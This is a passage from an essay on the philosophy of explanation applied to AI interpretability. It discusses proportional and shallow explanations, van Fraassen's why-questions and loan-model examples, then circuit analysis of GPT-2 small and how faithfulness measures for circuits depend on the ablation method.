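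McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, applies this idea to an imaginary loan application. A system rejects an applicant, and he receives the explanation that his employment contract is too short. The system had learned from biased data and would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. The explanation isn't exactly false, but it implies that a longer contract would have got him the loan. Intervening on both factors would show that he needed to change his contract and, absurdly, his ethnicity. The explanation needs more detail in this case because the omitted factor affects what he should do next.

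Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) discusses causes that are too specific or too general. McDonnell retells his example of a pigeon named Sophie, whose trainers have taught her to peck at red patches and nothing else. They show her a scarlet patch and she pecks. Saying she pecked "because it was scarlet" might suggest that a crimson patch would not have worked, while "because it was coloured" might suggest that a blue one would have. "Because it was red" avoids both mistakes. Yablo calls red proportional to the effect because it includes enough to cause the pecking and nothing extra.

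For the alarm network, "the first two detectors were on" corresponds to scarlet, "at least two were on" to red, and "at least one was on" to coloured. Yablo and Strevens therefore reach the same answer. Both disagree with the view that more information about the event is always better, which would favour scarlet over red.

McDonnell adds that if the laboratory has only scarlet and transparent patches, nobody there is likely to wonder about crimson or blue, and all three explanations seem acceptable. Similarly, if the alarm's third detector were permanently stuck off, "the first two detectors were on" and "at least two detectors were on" would describe exactly the same situations. Whether an explanation has too much detail can therefore depend on which alternatives are possible, as well as on the network.

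### In defence of detail

Many philosophers who write about mechanisms think that explanations usually have too little detail. A clinical trial can establish that a drug leads to recovery, but it does not show how the drug works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver made a similar criticism of the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. The model included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but not the molecular mechanism that opened and closed them. Craver therefore called it a "mechanism sketch" rather than a fully satisfactory explanation.

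Critics took this to mean that more detail is always better, which would make the full trace an excellent explanation. Craver and Kaplan's *Are More Details Better?* (2020) rejects that reading and argues that adding relevant detail improves an explanation, while adding irrelevant detail does not. Relevance depends on exactly what someone wants to explain. The complete explanation of a phenomenon would contain all the relevant factors and nothing else.

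On this view, describing how the network counts active detectors and applies two thresholds is better than stating only the rule. The description distinguishes this network from the one that checks pairs, and it helps an engineer predict what will happen if *h*₂ fails, which the rule alone cannot do. Adding the colour of the wires, or the third detector's state on an occasion when it made no difference, would not improve the explanation.

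Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a real case in which more detail helped. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Naming the label identifies the cause of the mistake, but Kästner and Crook point out that it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found units inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and helped people predict how CLIP would react to written labels in other images.

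Strevens and Craver therefore agree that an explanation should exclude whatever makes no difference. They disagree mainly about detail at lower levels. Strevens would let a scientist presuppose that the channels open and close, although he thinks explaining how would deepen the account. Craver regards the missing mechanism as a gap in the explanation. In the CLIP example, Craver's view seems right to me if the aim is to predict new failures, but the label may be enough of an explanation for someone who only wants to know why CLIP classified one apple as a phone.

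### Pegs and rabbits

Hilary Putnam argued in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) that an abstract explanation can be better than any detailed one. His example is a board with a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across, and a cubical peg slightly smaller than an inch. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone could deduce this from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam thought that such a deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. A good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg fits only the square hole, which would be true whether they were made of wood or steel.

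Lewis cited the same example, but he thought the particle account only delivers good information badly, by giving the listener more than he can handle. Putnam's point applies even to a listener who can follow every particle, because the deduction covers only this peg and does not show that the peg's material is irrelevant. Craver and Kaplan can also accept Putnam's verdict, as long as the exact positions of the particles are irrelevant to whether the peg goes through.

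Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) contains a similar example, in which a fox eats a rabbit. A detailed explanation is that the rabbit passed close to that fox at a particular time and place. A more abstract explanation is that there were many foxes in the area. If the rabbit had taken another path, a different fox would probably have eaten it, so the path made little difference to whether it survived, though it did affect which fox ate it and where.

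The amount of relevant detail depends on how precisely someone describes the outcome. Suppose a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9314 as the next token. Almost any change to the weights involved would alter the last decimal places, so an explanation of the exact figure would have to include a huge number of weights. Far fewer weights may affect whether "Paris" is the most likely token.

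### Choosing the variables

Laura Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016) that Woodward's account cannot by itself justify a preference for abstract explanations. A researcher must choose variables before intervening on them. Without further limits on this choice, Franklin-Hall argues, the account either fails to favour abstract explanations or favours ones so abstract that they are almost empty.

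Both problems can arise with the alarm. Suppose a researcher uses a variable with only two values, "only the first two detectors are on" and "no detectors are on". Changing its value always changes whether the alarm rings, so it seems to pass the test as well as "at least two detectors are on". She might then require a variable's values to cover every possible situation. But "at least two detectors are on, or someone presses the test button" would then do even better than the rule about detectors, because it covers every way of ringing the bell. Broadening the explanation further eventually leads to saying that the alarm rang because something sufficient to ring it happened.

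Strevens's requirement of cohesion would rule out the button, but only because he has a separate standard for which processes are alike. Franklin-Hall's objection is important for neural networks because they have no agreed list of high-level variables. A researcher can group activations in countless ways and intervene on any group she chooses. Even if her experiments show that a group affects the output, they don't show that it was the right group to choose.

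### If there is no short explanation

None of these theories guarantees that an outcome has a short explanation. A network with 20 detectors could ring an alarm for about half of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, as if they were chosen at random. To drop three detectors from an explanation, the alarm must also ring for the seven other combinations of their states, which has a probability of 1 in 128. There are 1,140 ways to choose three detectors, so about nine of them should work on average. For four detectors, the probability falls to 1 in 32,768, and there are only 4,845 ways to choose them. Strevens's procedure could therefore usually drop three detectors but rarely four, and the explanation would still have to list about 17 of the 20. The more general premises would mostly be lists of unrelated combinations.

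If parts of a large network work like this one, no theory of explanation will make those parts simple. Craver and Kaplan's standard would require nearly all the detail, since nearly all of it would be relevant. Railton and Lewis would still count a true statement about part of the computation as a partial explanation, but its author should make clear that it is partial. A researcher could also explain a less specific outcome, such as why a language model replied in French, without explaining each word it chose.

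Researchers can also conclude too soon that no short explanation exists. Kästner and Crook note that the relevant parts of a network are often patterns spread across many neurons or layers rather than single ones. Suppose the alarm with 20 detectors rang whenever an odd number of them were on. A researcher who switched one detector at a time would find that every detector made a difference on every input, so she could not remove any of them. She might decide the network was as disorderly as the coin-tossing one, unless she thought to check whether an odd number of detectors were on.

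## Can shallow explanations, and explanations of different kinds, be good ones?

A person can leave a detail out of an explanation because it makes no difference or because she doesn't know it. A driver can say why her car starts when she turns the key, but she probably can't answer more than one or two further questions. Her explanation is shallow, meaning it answers the first why-question but few or no further ones. It may still be true, and it may be all she needs.

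In *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, Wilson and Keil (1998) argue that nearly all everyday explanations are like the driver's. They wanted to know how explanations that contain so little can work as well as they do.

### Six features and no essence

Wilson and Keil begin with a loose definition of an explanation as "an apparently successful attempt to increase the understanding" of something. They draw six features from it:

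- People produce explanations, alone or together, so explanations often have social assumptions and consequences.
- An explanation is an attempt, so it can fail, and it fails when it doesn't increase understanding.
- Because its aim is understanding, it always has a psychological side.
- It may have an audience, but people also explain things to themselves.
- When it succeeds, it usually reflects something about how the world is, and so helps people build knowledge and better theories.
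- It has implications for other phenomena besides the one its author had in mind.

Wilson and Keil think each school of philosophy has concentrated on one or two of these features and neglected the rest. Hempel's generation, for example, emphasized the implications for other events so heavily that they treated explanation and prediction as nearly the same thing, and they said little about the people involved. Philosophers who studied explanation as a kind of communication wrote little about how it adds to knowledge.

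They also doubt that all explanations share an essence. Someone's explanation for being late for dinner, for example, has very little in common with the proof of a theorem. The right form for an explanation may depend on its subject, so biology may need a different kind from physics.

If they are right, a diagram of a circuit, the reasons for refusing a loan and a proof about a network's outputs can all be explanations, and none has to be the standard for the others. But this doesn't make all of them good. The definition requires only that an explanation seem to increase understanding, at least for a while, so a plausible but false story about a network would qualify.

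### Why the car starts

Most drivers can predict that their car will start when they turn the key. If asked why, they can say that the ignition switch is somehow connected to the battery and the engine, but few can answer the next "why" or "how".

The shallow answer is still useful. A parent might tell a new driver that turning the key sends energy from the battery to a starter motor, which turns over the engine, and also switches on the car's other electrical parts. If the car doesn't start and the radio is dead too, the new driver has a reason to suspect the battery. Wilson and Keil add that such knowledge helps people judge more detailed explanations.

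An explanation is shallow across levels if it stops at one level of description. Someone might know exactly how a blender's gears, blades and motor work together, but not how electromagnetism turns the motor. An explanation is shallow within a level if it has gaps at the level where the question arose, as the driver's explanation does. A person can have such gaps and still know a great deal about particular parts at other levels. For example, someone with the full trace of a large network knows how every multiplication works, but not how the multiplications combine to produce a sensible reply.

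A deeper explanation doesn't have to reach the most basic level. Wilson and Keil point out that a theory of how the agent of mad cow disease works doesn't need particle physics to be a proper theory. They think everyday explanations are shallow because people lack even this limited kind of theory.

Wilson and Keil consider two other possible reasons why people's explanations are shallow. The first is that people may know more than they say, because it is bad manners to give a listener too much information. But the explanations that people give themselves are just as shallow. They wonder how something works, decide that they know, and think no more about it. The second is that people have the theory but can't retrieve it or keep enough of it in mind. Wilson and Keil reply that explanations are shallow even when memory isn't under strain, and that people seem to give deeper ones only after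 learning the theory. They add that people have memorised long stories with complicated plots for thousands of years, though they admit that explaining a machine may place different demands on the mind. They also admit that there may be other reasons they haven't considered.

### Knowledge in other people's heads

Wilson and Keil argue that shallow explanations work because of a division of cognitive labour. They take the idea from Hilary Putnam, who observed that most people use the word "water" successfully although only experts know what water is made of. Similarly, a driver can rely on her shallow explanation because the theory she lacks exists "somewhere, just not in our heads", and a mechanic could continue the explanation where she stops.

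To use this arrangement, people need a rough idea of who knows what. Even preschool children seem to have one. In research from Keil's laboratory, a child might hear that Bill knows all about why magnets stick together, and John knows all about why a china lamp breaks when it falls. When asked who knows more about why a television picture goes fuzzy in a thunderstorm, children tended to pick the magnet expert. They could tell which explanations belonged together even though they had almost no idea how these things worked.

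On this view, a shallow explanation is good partly because someone could give a more detailed one. When the building manager says that the alarm rang because two detectors picked up smoke, an engineer could then go through the network step by step.

Passing the deeper knowledge on to a layperson is harder. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers giving her a sketch of the expert's explanation. The sketch may mislead her if nobody tells her how it differs from the full account, but telling her may cause the information overload that the sketch was supposed to prevent. Räz suggests providing an expert to guide her through the differences that matter for her purposes, but this requires far more resources than giving everyone the same sketch.

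### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who rely on other people's knowledge can mistake it for their own. Wilson and Keil mention early results in which many college students said they fully understood how toilets, contact lenses and bicycle gears worked. When asked to explain, a large percentage left out critical parts of the mechanism.

Rozenblit and Keil tested this systematically in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Participants rated how well they understood devices such as zips, helicopters and cylinder locks, on a scale from 1 (shallow) to 7 (deep). They then went through the following steps:

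1. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how a device worked and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a diagnostic question, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forward, and gave a third rating.
3. They read an expert's explanation, then rated how much they had understood at the start and how much they understood now.

Participants first rated their understanding towards the deep end of the scale. Their ratings fell sharply after they tried to explain the device, and fell again after the diagnostic question. After reading the expert's account, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow and that their new understanding was much deeper. This last rise suggests that they had not simply lost confidence in general. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It also occurs for natural processes such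 as tides, but it tends not to occur for stories, procedures or facts, such as a country's capital, which people usually notice they don't know.

Several later studies have found signs of the illusion with AI. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found it in people trying to understand a system that predicted loan defaults. Warren and colleagues (2023) studied a system that predicted whether a person had drunk too much to drive. Some participants read that a drinker would have been under the limit if he had drunk less, while others read that he was over the limit because of how much he had drunk. The first kind of explanation left people more satisfied and more trusting, but both kinds improved people's predictions of the system's decisions by about the same amount.

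Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked people to explain how a doctor or an AI system decides whether a mark on the skin might be cancerous. People realized how little they knew about the doctor's method when they tried to explain it, but trying to explain the AI system's method had less effect. This may be because the illusion of understanding is harder to dispel for AI, or because people claimed to understand the AI system less before explaining it.

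These results are a good reason to distrust ratings of how helpful an explanation is, since such ratings may measure only its plausibility. Asking people to predict what the system will do is a better test, and it may also show them what they don't understand.

### When no expert has the theory

A plumber can correct someone who is wrong about how a toilet works. There may be nobody who can do this for a large neural network, because even the engineers who built it and have its weights often can't explain how it produces a particular ability.

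People seem reluctant to call something an explanation if nobody understands it. Lombrozo's *Explanation*, a review of research in philosophy and psychology, describes experiments by Waskan and colleagues (2014) about a fictional scientist's computer model of gamma-ray bursts. Participants read that the scientist had made sense of the model, that someone eventually would, or that nobody ever could because it was too complex. They were later asked whether the text had contained a sentence calling the model an explanation. Over 80 per cent of those told that the scientist understood the model wrongly remembered such a sentence, compared with about 50 per cent in each of the other groups. Working scientists showed the same pattern, with fewer errors. Lombrozo cautions that participants may have been responding to whether the model had any large-scale patterns to find, rather than to whether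 anyone had understood them. The experiments also show only how people use the word "explanation", and an account that nobody understands yet could still be correct.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation often doesn't need a deeper one behind it. He draws on Marr's distinction between tasks that a theory can break down into manageable parts and tasks that depend on many processes at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli puts neural networks and human judgement in the second group. Yet people accept explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that it hoped to protect the parks. Scans of the councillors' brains during the vote, though much more detailed, would help residents much less.

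He proposes the same standard for machines that take over human decisions. An explanation should be short and refer to something like beliefs and goals, and it should allow people to predict the system's behaviour considerably better than chance. He thinks this is often enough for someone with the relevant expertise to judge whether a decision was justified. For example, a network that assesses prisoners for parole might behave as if it believed serious offenders over a certain age were high-risk. If it also behaved as if it believed Hispanic prisoners were high-risk, a prisoner could challenge its decision without knowing anything about its weights.

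The comparison with human beings is partly fair, since courts don't require a theory of the judge's brain. But people have a lifetime of experience of how beliefs and aims lead to actions, and much less of how networks fail. A short rule might also predict a network's decisions well without matching the reasons for them. McDonnell's imaginary loan applicant, for example, might not have learned of the bias against him from a good record of predictions.

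Dressel and Farid (2018) showed that a formula with two variables, an offender's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as a tool that American courts use to assess that risk. Zerilli takes their work to show that these two variables are enough to predict the tool's scores, although the tool uses 137. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, so the result doesn't show that the short formula explains the tool's decisions.

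When no expert has the deeper theory, experiments can partly substitute for it. A mechanic knows that the battery matters because she knows how cars work, but a driver could also find out by disconnecting it. A researcher can test a shallow explanation of a network by changing an input or an activation and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If it does, she has some reason to trust the explanation in situations like those she has tested. With a deeper theory, she would also know when to stop trusting it.

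### What a why-question asks for

Two people can need different explanations of the same event even if both are experts, because they may be asking different questions. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen analysed explanations as answers to why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "Why did Adam, rather than someone else, eat it?" or "Why did he eat the apple rather than the pie?" "Nobody else was there" answers the first question, and "He was on a diet" might answer the second.

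Van Fraassen held that a why-question has three parts:

- The topic, *P*, is the statement that the question is about, such as "Adam ate the apple".
- The contrast class, *X*, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as "Adam ate the apple" and "Adam ate the pie".
- The relevance relation, *R*, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

He therefore represented a question as *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩. An answer has the form "*P*, rather than the rest of *X*, because *A*". It is correct if *P* is true, every other member of *X* is false, *A* is true, and *A* bears the relation *R* to *P* and *X*. If Adam ate both the apple and the pie, the question of why he ate the apple rather than the pie doesn't arise.

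The relevance relation is necessary because a topic and a contrast class may not settle what someone wants to know. If a child asks why blood circulates through the body, a true answer could give a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a purpose (the tissues need oxygen).

### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a bank uses a one-layer network to decide on loans. It computes a score as follows:

score = income + 5 × years in current job − 2 × debts − 15 if the applicant lives in the east of the city

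Income and debts are in thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant from the east earns €35,000, owes €5,000 and has been in her job for two years. The bank's software loses the last figure and enters 0. Her score is 35 + 0 − 10 − 15 = 10, so she is refused. A man in the west with the same recorded figures scores 25 and gets a loan.

| Who asks | Topic | Alternative | What counts as relevant | Answer |
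|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The model refused her | It approved her | Things she could change | With no debts, she would have scored 20 |
| An engineer | The model refused her | It approved her | Faults in the data or software | With the correct 2 years in her job, she would have scored 20 |
| An auditor | The model refused the applicant from the east | It refused the man from the west | Differences in how the model treats groups | The model subtracts 15 points for living in the east |
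| A scientist | Training produced a penalty for the east | Training produced no penalty | Facts about the data and training | Most past loans in the east dated from a recession, when many borrowers defaulted |

All four answers are true, and none makes another unnecessary. The applicant and the engineer share a topic and an alternative, and differ only in what they count as relevant. The auditor compares two people, while the scientist isn't asking about this applicant. To check her answer, the scientist would have to retrain the model without the loans from the recession.

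The applicant could still be worse off after getting the answer she asked for, because she might pay off €5,000 to be approved by a model that should have approved her already. Räz warns that a contrast can exclude the thing that needs explaining. If an applicant asks only how she would have to change to get a different result, she takes the model for granted, even though the bank perhaps should have used another one.

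Räz therefore disagrees with the psychologically minded view, which he attributes to Tim Miller, that all explanations are contrastive. A person may ask which inputs the model used. Räz counts the answer as a partial explanation because the inputs help determine the output, even though the question isn't a why-question and has no contrast class. In this case, that answer would be the most useful thing the bank could tell her, because she would see the 0 and know it was wrong. She could also ask an open question about why the model refused her, which the bank could answer completely by giving her the formula. It couldn't do this if the model were a network too complicated for her to grasp.

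Räz also recommends distinguishing what someone wants to explain from what they use to explain it. Either might be the data, the trained model, the function it computes or the training procedure. An applicant may want to explain only why she was refused, but the best explanation may still include facts about the model and its training. For instance, if she learned that the penalty for the east came from an old recession, she would have a good argument against it.

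### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. Without limits, any true statement can explain any other. Their argument works for the loan as follows:

1. Take a true topic, such as "the model refused the applicant", and the false alternative "the model approved her".
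2. Take any other true statement, such as "it rained in Lisbon that morning".
3. Define a relevance relation that holds between the statement about rain and this topic and contrast class.
4. "The model refused her, rather than approving her, because it rained in Lisbon" now meets every condition for a correct answer.

Kitcher and Salmon's example explained the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. If a bank could choose its own relevance relation, it could presumably explain its decision on an application by the applicant's file number.

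Van Fraassen did give criteria for ranking answers. A good answer should be probable given what people know, favour the topic over the alternatives, and compare well with other available answers. The rain answer does badly because rain doesn't make a refusal any more likely. But the ranking relies on background knowledge, and someone who believed that rain in Lisbon affected the bank's computers could rate the answer highly. She would be wrong because rain doesn't affect the computers, and that fact doesn't depend on her interests or the context in which she asked.

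The more convincing reply is that people can choose which question an explanation answers, but not what the correct answer is. The applicant can decide to consider only things she could change, but she can't decide whether paying off her debts would have changed the decision. Räz similarly distinguishes ordinary from radical context dependence. If someone asks which inputs close to hers would have reversed a decision, an adequate answer has to draw on facts about where the model's decision changes. Railton and Lewis could also accept this reply, since both held that the asker's interests determine which part of a larger body of facts she should be told.

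This reply still needs an account of which relations are acceptable. Allowing only causal relations seems too narrow, because some explanations are mathematical and others refer to a purpose. Räz hopes that there is a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation and a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but says that nobody has identified them yet. In the loan example, we can rule out the rain and the file number by requiring only that changing a factor cited in an answer would change what the answer is supposed to explain.

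### The pragmatic turn in AI

These arguments reached AI mainly through people who asked what explanations of a model should achieve. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct answer to a question from one that is good for a particular audience. It argues that explainable AI should aim for good answers, because an explanation is pointless if its audience can't understand it. Different audiences know different things, so one event can have several good explanations. This leaves a problem much like Kitcher and Salmon's, which is to find a standard that doesn't depend entirely on the audience.

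Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers won't have a clear goal until they know what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision. He would make understanding the aim and relax the requirement that everything in an explanation be true, a requirement he thinks is impossible to meet for many machine learning models. He concludes that the best way to understand such a model as a whole is through a simpler model that approximates it.

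In his later chapter *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes replacing the word "explainable" with "understandable" and judging people's understanding by how successfully they use a system. He rejects the claim by Erasmus and colleagues that a list of a network's weights can explain its output in Hempel's sense. Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights contains only particular facts about one network. This argument strengthens Schuster and Boge's similar doubt.

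Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well. This seems to be a mistake. If many sets would perform equally well, the training data don't determine which one a network will end up with, but someone who has the network can still read the weights it did end up with. A company may keep the weights secret, but that is a separate obstacle from the one Páez describes.

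Using a system successfully is a reasonable sign of understanding it, but that depends on the kind of success. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary example, people who used a display of marked words made better decisions but learned nothing true about how the model worked. A stricter test would be whether a person can also predict what the model would do if someone changed it or gave it an unfamiliar kind of case.

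Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations. First, if people must be able to grasp an explanation, its success may depend on the individual. Science limits this danger because a community, rather than one person, judges what people with suitable training can grasp, although the community can disagree or be wrong. Second, explanations can become less true because people often distort some of the facts to make them easier to grasp. Both threats are hard to avoid entirely. Räz asks that people at least label their distortions, but he observes that others tend to drop the labels when they repeat the explanation.

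### Is there one right way to divide up a network?

Pluralism is the view that one thing can have several good explanations of different kinds. It is easy to accept for the loan, because the four people asked different questions. It is more controversial in research on the inside of networks, where some scientists hope to discover a network's true parts, which they sometimes call carving the network at its joints.

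Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that there is one true way to divide up a network. They draw on biology, where a scientist may study an ecosystem, an organism, an organ or a molecule. Depending on the purpose, the firing of a nerve cell can be treated as a single step or as a mechanism to be explained by the opening and closing of channels. Both accounts describe real mechanisms, and neither is more mechanistic. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

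Their argument is good evidence that a network can have several correct descriptions at different levels, but weaker evidence that several descriptions at the same level are equally good. Biologists who disagree about which channels open when a nerve cell fires don't usually conclude that all their accounts are correct. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi can consistently believe both that a network has a single idealized inner account, the ur-explanation, and that different people need different explanations of it.

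Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations value-laden because people's aims affect which explanation is best and how much evidence researchers demand before accepting one. In this respect, they liken interpretability to climate science or public health rather than theoretical physics, because many researchers hope to use their results to make AI safer or to inform how governments regulate it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe has good reason to demand more evidence than someone who is merely curious, but both must accept the result of the same experiment.

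They also call explanations theory-laden, because researchers bring assumptions to their work even when they seem to rely only on the data. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into features that nobody specified in advance. But a researcher who uses one assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The tool may still produce a tidy list of features if these assumptions are wrong.

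Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that any interpretation of a network is "at a given scale of precision". At the greatest precision, an explanation would capture a lot of noise along with useful information. They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a bank explains its loan model with a short rule that leaves out the 15-point penalty for living in the east but is otherwise exact. If 5 per cent of applicants live in the east and the penalty turns an approval into a refusal for a fifth of them, the rule will mispredict the decision for 1 per cent of all applicants. An overall accuracy of 99 per cent might satisfy a manager who wants to forecast how many loans the bank will make. Among applicants in the east, however, the rule is only 80 per cent accurate, and every error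 is a refusal that it fails to predict.

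## How much of the computation do circuit explanations keep?

Strevens's procedure explains an outcome by removing every factor that isn't needed to produce it. Researchers who look for circuits in a network do something similar. They choose one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and try to find the small part of the computational graph that produces it. The circuit is much easier to read than a full trace, but it omits most of the network, so they need a way to check that the omitted parts don't matter to the behaviour.

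### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences like this by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

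GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total for each token, and later components take that total as input.

Wang and colleagues used ablation to find out which heads mattered. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see how the output changes. The simplest kind sets the activity to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the activity's usual level. So they replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that the head is passing on a name, but not which name or whether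 the sentence repeats it.

They also used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computes for a different input. Their version, path patching, changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but on the direct route from one head to the output, they substituted that head's activation from a sentence with three random names. If the logit difference fell, the head had contributed directly to the model's output of "Mary". Three heads near the end of the network had this effect. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and continued backwards through the network.

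They concluded that the model follows three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for "subject") stop later heads from copying "John".
3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Separate experiments supported these descriptions. In one, Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover head would output if it drew only on one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

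The whole circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the right name's score, possibly to keep the model from being too confident. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 per cent, but they count each head separately at every position in the sentence. If we count each head once, the circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which have about twice as many weights as the heads and which Wang and colleagues left running. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit relies on a lot of computation that the explanation leaves out.

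### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) the average when every head outside the circuit *C* is ablated. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** the two should remain similar when they lose the same parts, so |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
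- **Minimality:** every head *v* should matter in some situation, so there should be a set *K* of other heads for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

The faithfulness test compares the circuit's outputs with the model's, so it measures behavioural faithfulness. The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

The second test is needed because a network may have two parts that can each do the same job. A circuit containing only one of them would pass the first test, even though the network uses both. The name mover heads are a similar case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. These backup heads are like Suzy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Billy's had not.

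The circuit seemed complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, from both the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit's score and the model's up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit did better on minimality, although some heads contributed only about 1 per cent of the original score.

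Faithfulness alone would have been a poor way to choose between the circuits. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score, had a gap of only 0.1. This made it at least as faithful as the larger circuit, but it was easier to show that the smaller one was incomplete.

Even an incomplete circuit can help people predict a model's mistakes. Since this one depends on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected the model to have trouble if both names were repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The wrong name then scored higher than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

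### Why the score depends on the test

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher must decide what will replace the parts she removes. Suppose someone claims that *h*₁ is the important part of the alarm network and that *h*₂ can be removed. Over the eight possible inputs, the full network's average output is 0.5, but the reduced network's average depends on what replaces *h*₂.

| Replacement for *h*₂ | Average output |
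|---|---|
| Zero | 0.625 |
| Its average over all eight inputs (0.125) | 0.5 |
| Its value when all three detectors are on (1) | −0.375 |

With the second replacement, the reduced network gets a perfect score even though it outputs 1.875 instead of 1 when all three detectors are on. The score compares averages, so errors on different inputs cancel out. Wang and colleagues' test also compares averages, so it could miss errors in the same way.

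Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested edges instead of heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head and each MLP is a node. In one task, the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should prefer "are" to "is". For every edge outside the circuit, Hanna and colleagues substituted the value from a run on "The key on the cabinet". The circuit was faithful if the model still preferred "are" by about the same amount. They scored it as follows:

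faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

Here *b* is the full model's performance on the original sentences, *b*′ is its performance on the altered ones, and *m* is the circuit's performance. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that recovered at least 85 per cent of the performance with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650.

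Testing each edge in a separate run is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as an activation changes, to estimate the effect of changing each edge. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient is zero at the original activation but not further away. Hanna and colleagues improved the estimate by averaging the gradient at five points between the altered input and the original.

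On many tasks, their circuits were more faithful than the older method's, even though both methods found most of the components in circuits that researchers had identified by slower experiments. They concluded that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. A circuit could contain 25 of the right 26 heads and still fail if the missing head was the only link to the output. The known circuit may also be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues' was.

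*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found faithfulness scores to be highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers perform the ablation. This gives some reason to doubt that replacing activations with averages would give similar results to Hanna and colleagues' own method, as they thought it would. A figure such as 87 per cent therefore depends on the inputs, what the researcher ablated and what she put in its place.

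### Replacing parts of the network with readable ones

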